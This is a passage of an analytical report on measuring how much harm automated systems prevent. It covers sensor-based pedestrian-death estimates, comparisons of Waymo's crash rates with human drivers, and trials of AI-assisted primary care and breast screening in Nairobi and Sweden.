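A simpler method is to ask whether a car's sensors could have detected the victim. Combs, Sandt and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Vehicles and Pedestrian Safety*, applied it to nearly 5,000 pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2015. They worked out the conditions in which each type of sensor functions, then counted the deaths that occurred in those conditions. The share of deaths in which a car could have detected the pedestrian ranged from less than 30 per cent to more than 90 per cent, depending on the sensors.

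Slides from the study, which Shay and colleagues reproduce, show why the range is so wide. Combs and colleagues judged 130 of 4,773 deaths physically unavoidable. They treated cameras as ineffective in darkness or low light, where 76 per cent of the other deaths happened, so a car with only cameras could have detected at most about a quarter of the victims. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, works in the dark, but they ruled it out in fog and rain (10 per cent of deaths), around reflective surfaces (14 per cent) and at close range (10 per cent). Radar had difficulty detecting stationary pedestrians (6 per cent). A combination of all three did best because each could detect some of the pedestrians the others missed.

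These figures describe sensors available in December 2017, and the rule for cameras was probably too strict even then, since headlights and street lamps give a camera some light. The method is otherwise generous, because it assumes that the software interprets every signal perfectly and that some manoeuvre would have saved the pedestrian. Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe would count as avoidable by this method because the car's radar detected her. Some pedestrians also come into view too late. British data in *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users* suggest that around half of pedestrian accidents happen away from crossings, many of them where parked vehicles block the driver's view. Better sensors on the car can't detect a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle that blocks their signals too.

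The study is most useful for estimating coverage. Combs and colleagues expected companies to introduce self-driving cars first on motorways and in selected urban areas. Of the 3,635 pedestrian deaths for which the type of road was recorded, 601, or 17 per cent, happened on motorways. A system that operated only on motorways and prevented 90 per cent of the deaths there would therefore prevent only about 15 per cent of the total.

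A map of where a system operates doesn't always show how much of the harm it covers, because risk also varies within an area. Shetty and colleagues estimated that, on a 12-mile stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway in California, a left turn was 26 times as likely to end in a crash as a lane change, and that left turns were about 100 times as risky at the most dangerous junction as at the safest. A taxi company that programs its cars to avoid difficult left turns may therefore cover most of the journeys in a city but much less of the harm.

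### Stating the range and the assumptions

The four estimates differ in what they count and how they decide what a machine would prevent.

| Estimate | Harm counted | Basis for prevention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues: 33% | Crashes serious enough for an ambulance and a tow truck | Assumed perfect perception, otherwise human errors | Every vehicle, all roads |
| PAVE: 72% | The same crashes | As above, plus full compliance with traffic law | Every vehicle, all roads |
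| Scanlon and colleagues: 100% as initiator, 82% as responder | Fatal crashes | Simulated software from February 2021 | One vehicle at a time, roads up to 45 mph in one city |
| Combs and colleagues: under 30% to over 90% | Pedestrian deaths | Sensor range, with perfect software | Every vehicle, all roads |

None of these figures subtracts new harm or lost recoveries. PAVE's statement also described IIHS's 34 per cent as a share of road deaths, but the study had counted crashes.

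New harm is the hardest term to estimate in advance because serious accidents are rare. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles on public roads in 2019 without a high-severity collision. A common statistical rule of thumb is that if an event has not happened in N miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ N. The 2019 record was therefore consistent with a fatal crash every two million miles, about 50 times the human rate. The software would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher than the human one. Until then, estimates should include a wide range for new harm.

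An analyst can show how much each assumption matters by changing one at a time. The next table does this for the worked example, starting from the avoidable share of 32 per cent, which was calculated on the assumption that mixed events need both errors.

| Assumption | Values tried | Avoidable share |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudgements prevented | 20% to 60% | 29% to 36% |
| Mixed events | Either error suffices, or both are needed | 27% to 32% |
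| New harm | 16 units to 4 units | 28% to 35% |
| Coverage | 40% to 80% | 22% to 43% |
| All four together | Least to most favourable | 12% to 51% |

The four assumptions are unlikely to all be at their worst or all at their best at once, so the last row gives outer limits, not a likely range. Coverage makes the largest difference in this example, so finding out where the system will operate would narrow the range more than another study of how often operators are distracted.

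A published estimate should also name the system's version and the behaviour its developers chose, such as whether the system may exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic. It should report separately any groups of accidents that get worse. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* points out that a self-driving car can match a skilled driver's average across a category of situations while handling some of them worse. A pedestrian in a situation the car handles worse is less safe than before, even if the average has not changed.

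The estimate also has to specify what the machine replaces. Scanlon and colleagues note that few of the cars in the Chandler crashes had automatic emergency braking. More cars will have it in future, so some of the crashes that a self-driving car would prevent will no longer happen to human drivers either. An estimate for a city's taxis should compare the machine with a human driver in a modern car, because that is what passengers would otherwise use.

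## What has been measured where AI systems already do the work?

By the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles with no human driver, enough to compare their crashes directly with those of human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger made the comparison for IIHS in *Rise of the machines* (2026). IIHS had earlier forecast that self-driving cars might prevent only a third of crashes. Medicine has fewer measurements of this kind, and most concern software that assists a clinician.

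### Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024

Crash reports from companies and ordinary drivers aren't directly comparable, because a federal order at first required companies to report any physical contact, while more than half of ordinary crashes never reach the police. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' accounts of 977 incidents and discarded about a quarter, in which a person was driving, the car was not on a public road, or there was no real crash. For the other 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

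Waymo's 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles. People driving in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval, 60 to 75 per cent). It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The mix of cities hardly affects the overall comparison. At each city's human crash rate, people driving Waymo's miles would have had about 192 crashes, three times as many as Waymo.

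The table compares Waymo's crashes of several types with the number expected at the human rate over the same distance.

| Crash type | Expected | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit another car from behind | 22 | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Was hit from behind | 22 | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Side impact or angled collision | 59 | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
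| Only one vehicle involved | 27 | 4 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The two expected figures for rear-end crashes are equal because the study counted only two-vehicle crashes, each with one striking car and one struck car. Waymo's cars almost never hit another vehicle from behind, but other drivers still hit them. The interval for being struck barely includes no difference from the expected figure.

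Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Crashes in which anyone was injured were 82 per cent below the human benchmark. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at human rates, a reduction of 96 per cent. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of 48 per cent. Front-to-rear crashes made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth expected at human rates. An earlier peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), found the same 96 per cent reduction at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent.

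### From crash types to errors

Crash types describe how vehicles collided, not the error that led to the crash. A driver can hit the car in front because of a slip, a mistake or a violation, so when a Waymo avoids such a collision, the crash table doesn't show which kind of error the software removed.

Eric Teoh, the lead author, attributes the result partly to the cars' lack of human weaknesses. "They also they don't get distracted, they also don't get drunk," he says in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), adding that to his knowledge they don't speed either. The fall in single-vehicle crashes fits this explanation, since drunk, sleepy and speeding drivers often run off the road with no other vehicle involved.

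Attention and sobriety alone probably can't explain a 96 per cent fall at intersections. Alert, sober drivers still misjudge gaps and sometimes run red lights, so Waymo's software has presumably avoided many such mistakes and violations too. But neither study counted how many difficult turns the cars made. If the software chose routes with fewer left turns across traffic, part of the fall would come from avoiding those turns.

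Teoh and colleagues also judged whether the automated car was the primary contributor to each crash, and answered yes or maybe for 10 of Waymo's 64 crashes. They did not make this judgment for human drivers' crashes, but a rough comparison is possible. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If each crash had one driver who was the primary contributor, those drivers would account for 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 56 per cent, of all crash involvements.

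| Crashes per million miles | People | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly due to this driver or car | 2.3 | 0.2 | 91% lower |
| Mainly due to someone or something else | 1.8 | 1.1 | 40% lower |

The percentages happen to match those for striking and being struck from behind. They are only as reliable as the companies' accounts of the crashes, which may understate the car's role. Even so, both comparisons suggest that Waymo has removed most of the crashes its own driving would cause, and that other people's errors now cause most of the remaining crashes.

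*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar pattern without using mileage data, so it could include every American operator. It used a language model to sort the companies' crash reports by type, then compared the mix with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. In collisions between vehicles going straight on crossing roads, the automated car was stationary in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for human-driven cars. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, automated cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck.

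That ratio would also fall if automated cars braked abruptly and were hit from behind more often. Scanlon and four other Waymo researchers raise a similar objection in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. The method uses how often a car is struck as a stand-in for distance driven, but automation may change how often that happens. The IIHS study avoids this problem for Waymo because it uses mileage data, and it shows that both rates fell.

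The IIHS forecast that automation would prevent about a third of crashes assumed that every car in the country was automated and made human-like decisions. Waymo's results don't refute that forecast, because its cars shared city streets with human drivers and evidently did not make decisions like them. The results do count against the assumption of human-like decisions, which PAVE had also disputed, but they don't show how much better perception would achieve by itself. They also don't confirm PAVE's figure of 72 per cent, because Waymo's 68 per cent is a fall in one fleet's crash rate while other drivers were still making errors.

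### An average driver or a careful one

The human rate of 4.06 includes people who were drunk, texting or racing. A car that merely matched such an average would be "somewhere between drunk and sober", as Goodall (2021) puts it in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*. He estimated how often a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver crashes, using a study that had filmed more than 3,500 volunteers over about 30 million miles. Such driving made up 18.7 per cent of the sampled driving but only 12.3 per cent of the crashes:

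crash rate of all driving ÷ crash rate of careful driving = 0.187 ÷ 0.123 ≈ 1.5

A careful driver has about a third fewer crashes than people in general. Nearly all of the difference comes from attention. Removing drunk driving alone lowered the crash rate by half a per cent, probably because few of the sampled trips involved alcohol and most of the recorded crashes were minor. Alcohol matters far more in fatal crashes.

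If Goodall's ratio held for police-reported crashes, a careful driver would have about 2.7 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 1.28 would be roughly 53 per cent lower. A careful driver would then achieve about half of Waymo's improvement over the average driver. The calculation is rough, because Goodall's data include bumps that nobody would report, but it suggests how much the choice of baseline matters.

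The right baseline depends on the decision. A city measuring how robotaxis affect its roads should compare them with its current drivers. Someone who never drinks or texts at the wheel and is deciding whether to take a Waymo or drive should compare it with careful drivers. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) reports that Waymo uses a similar baseline, a model of an always-attentive driver, to test its software before release. Waymo says it can't turn that model into a crash rate for the road because nobody knows how many miles people drive with constant attention.

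Waymo cites a comparison of insurance claims over about 25 million miles, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's property damage claims were 88 per cent below those of all human drivers, and its injury claims were 92 per cent below. The reductions were slightly smaller when compared with people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, at 86 and 90 per cent.

### How fair is the comparison?

Researchers from Waymo, IIHS, Cruise, universities and insurers agreed on fifteen recommendations for such studies, published as *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024; RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). They recommend comparing automated and human drivers on similar roads, in similar places and for crashes of similar severity, stating the uncertainty, and preferring assumptions that make the automated car look worse. An international standard based partly on the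 checklist is in preparation.

One recommendation is to avoid the easy mistake of comparing crashes per mile with crashed vehicles per mile. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each of them has crashed after 100. Comparing one crash in 200 miles with a robotaxi that also crashed after 100 would wrongly suggest that the robotaxi was twice as dangerous.

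The IIHS study counts vehicles correctly and treats every "maybe" as a reportable crash. It could not match human driving to Waymo's by time of day, type of vehicle or exact street. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, although many of the human crash records lack a speed limit. Waymo's own benchmark matches location more closely by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

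**Other companies and roads.** Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that was high or low for the distance driven. Waymo's cars stayed off freeways during the study, so the researchers excluded freeway crashes from the human data. Freeways account for 22 per cent of people's police-reported crash involvements in these areas, so Waymo's service covered roads that account for at most 78 per cent. Waymo still has too few freeway miles for a comparison, but Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have prepared separate human benchmarks for when it has enough.

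**Empty cars.** Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes. An empty car has no occupants to be hurt, though it can still injure people outside it. Jang found that someone was injured in 44 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes when the automated car was occupied and 14 per cent when it was empty, compared with 66 per cent for human-driven cars. He estimates that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the difference in severity, but they don't explain why there were fewer crashes. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent.

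**Unreported crashes.** Waymo raises human drivers' injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. IIHS instead removed Waymo's trivial crashes and found an 81 per cent reduction. It is reassuring that the two methods give similar results, although both rely on crash reports that the companies wrote.

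**Deaths.** The 64 crashes killed nobody, but this is very weak evidence about the risk of death. At the human rate, a fleet would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of none. Over 271 million miles the expected number is about six, and Waymo says that it still hasn't driven far enough to report deaths separately. A 2016 RAND paper that Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers* estimated that clear evidence would require hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. Waymo has had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about 3 instead of 58. That is encouraging, but the RAVE checklist warns against assuming that less severe crashes have the same causes as more severe ones.

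Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no collision. Claims Journal reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, including some that had blocked ambulances and firefighters. If a patient dies because an ambulance was delayed this way, the death will not appear in Waymo's crash data. Most human drivers recognise a siren and pull over, so some of these cases are probably new errors. No one has published a rate for them.

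### Fewer errors in clinics

In medicine, the best field evidence concerns AI that assists clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on a language model from OpenAI, whose staff helped write the study. The tool checked the clinician's notes during the visit and warned of likely errors. The clinician could change the plan or ignore the warning. Independent physicians later reviewed a sample of the records.

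| Part of the visit | Errors with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% fewer |
| Choosing tests | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 13% fewer |

Like crash types, these categories show where an error appeared but not what caused it. If the notes don't mention a child's vaccinations, the clinician may have asked about them and not written down the answer. The reviewers saw only the records, and the tool prompted clinicians to complete them, so some of the improvement in history-taking may only reflect more complete notes.

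Patients did not clearly benefit. At follow-up, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. Prescribing an antibiotic for a cold, for example, is a treatment error, but the patient will usually be well within a week or two. To detect a difference of half a percentage point reliably, a study would need answers from about 25,000 patients in each group, more than this one had. The tool may still have reduced harm, but the drop in errors is not enough to show that it did.

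MASAI, a breast screening trial in Sweden, comes closer to measuring harm and to testing AI as a replacement for radiologists. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the riskiest, so the software replaced the second reader for most women. The AI system cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

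The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, include the rate of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse, and it met that standard. Interval cancers are a better measure than a reviewer's opinion because they are actual disease that screening did not catch in time. However, they include both tumours that were visible on the mammogram and tumours that had not yet grown.

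Neither study shows how AI would perform alone. In Nairobi, clinicians still made errors before the tool warned them, so many of the errors missing from the final records had been corrected rather than prevented. If AI replaced the clinicians, their errors would stop, but they would no longer be there to ignore the tool's bad advice. In Sweden, a radiologist read every scan, so the trial can't show how many cancers would have been missed without one.

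### What incident reports should record

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the current data collection system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. NHTSA set up its crash reports mainly to find defects, and they omit miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) says more generally that incident reports reveal safety events, but comparisons also need a measure of the opportunities for such events. In a clinic, this would be the number of consultations or prescriptions.

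Companies also fill in the forms inconsistently. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered "remote". Jang found that selecting only "none" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. The written accounts also omit details. An airbag deployed in 112 crashes, but Jang's model rated 20 of them as too minor to report to the police because the account never mentioned the airbag. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this from the company's description in only seven.

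Teoh and colleagues recommend one record per crash, the same codes for crash type and injury that police data use, and monthly mileage for each location. They also want each report to record who or what was driving immediately before impact, and to distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only responds to its queries. These changes would make crash rates easier to compare, but they would not be enough to compare classes of error, as the next table shows.

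| What to record | In a car | In a clinic | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | Sensor data; what any remote assistant could see | Notes and test results at the time | Missing information from misread information |
| Interpretation | How the software classified each object and predicted its path | Diagnoses considered, with their probabilities if given | A failure to recognise something from a bad plan |
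| Plan | Intended manoeuvre and the rules that applied | Intended treatment and any guideline it departed from | A mistake from a violation |
| Action | What the car did | What the patient received | A slip or lapse from a mistake |
| Recovery | Who or what limited the harm | The clinician's plan before and after the AI's advice | A removed error from one that somebody caught |

Waymo could probably fill in most of the car column from its logs. The detail matters because similar illegal passes of school buses involved a badly ranked rule in some incidents and a remote assistant's wrong answer in another.

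Human drivers' errors are harder to measure. A police officer can record that a driver turned across oncoming traffic, but has to rely on the driver's word for whether she looked. A new survey in cities with robotaxis, modelled on the American one of 2005 to 2007, could use the same codes for human drivers and robotaxis. The robotaxis' sensors could also help, because they track surrounding vehicles. When a driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo, the recording may show how closely she was following and when she began to brake, which most crash investigators have not been able to find out.
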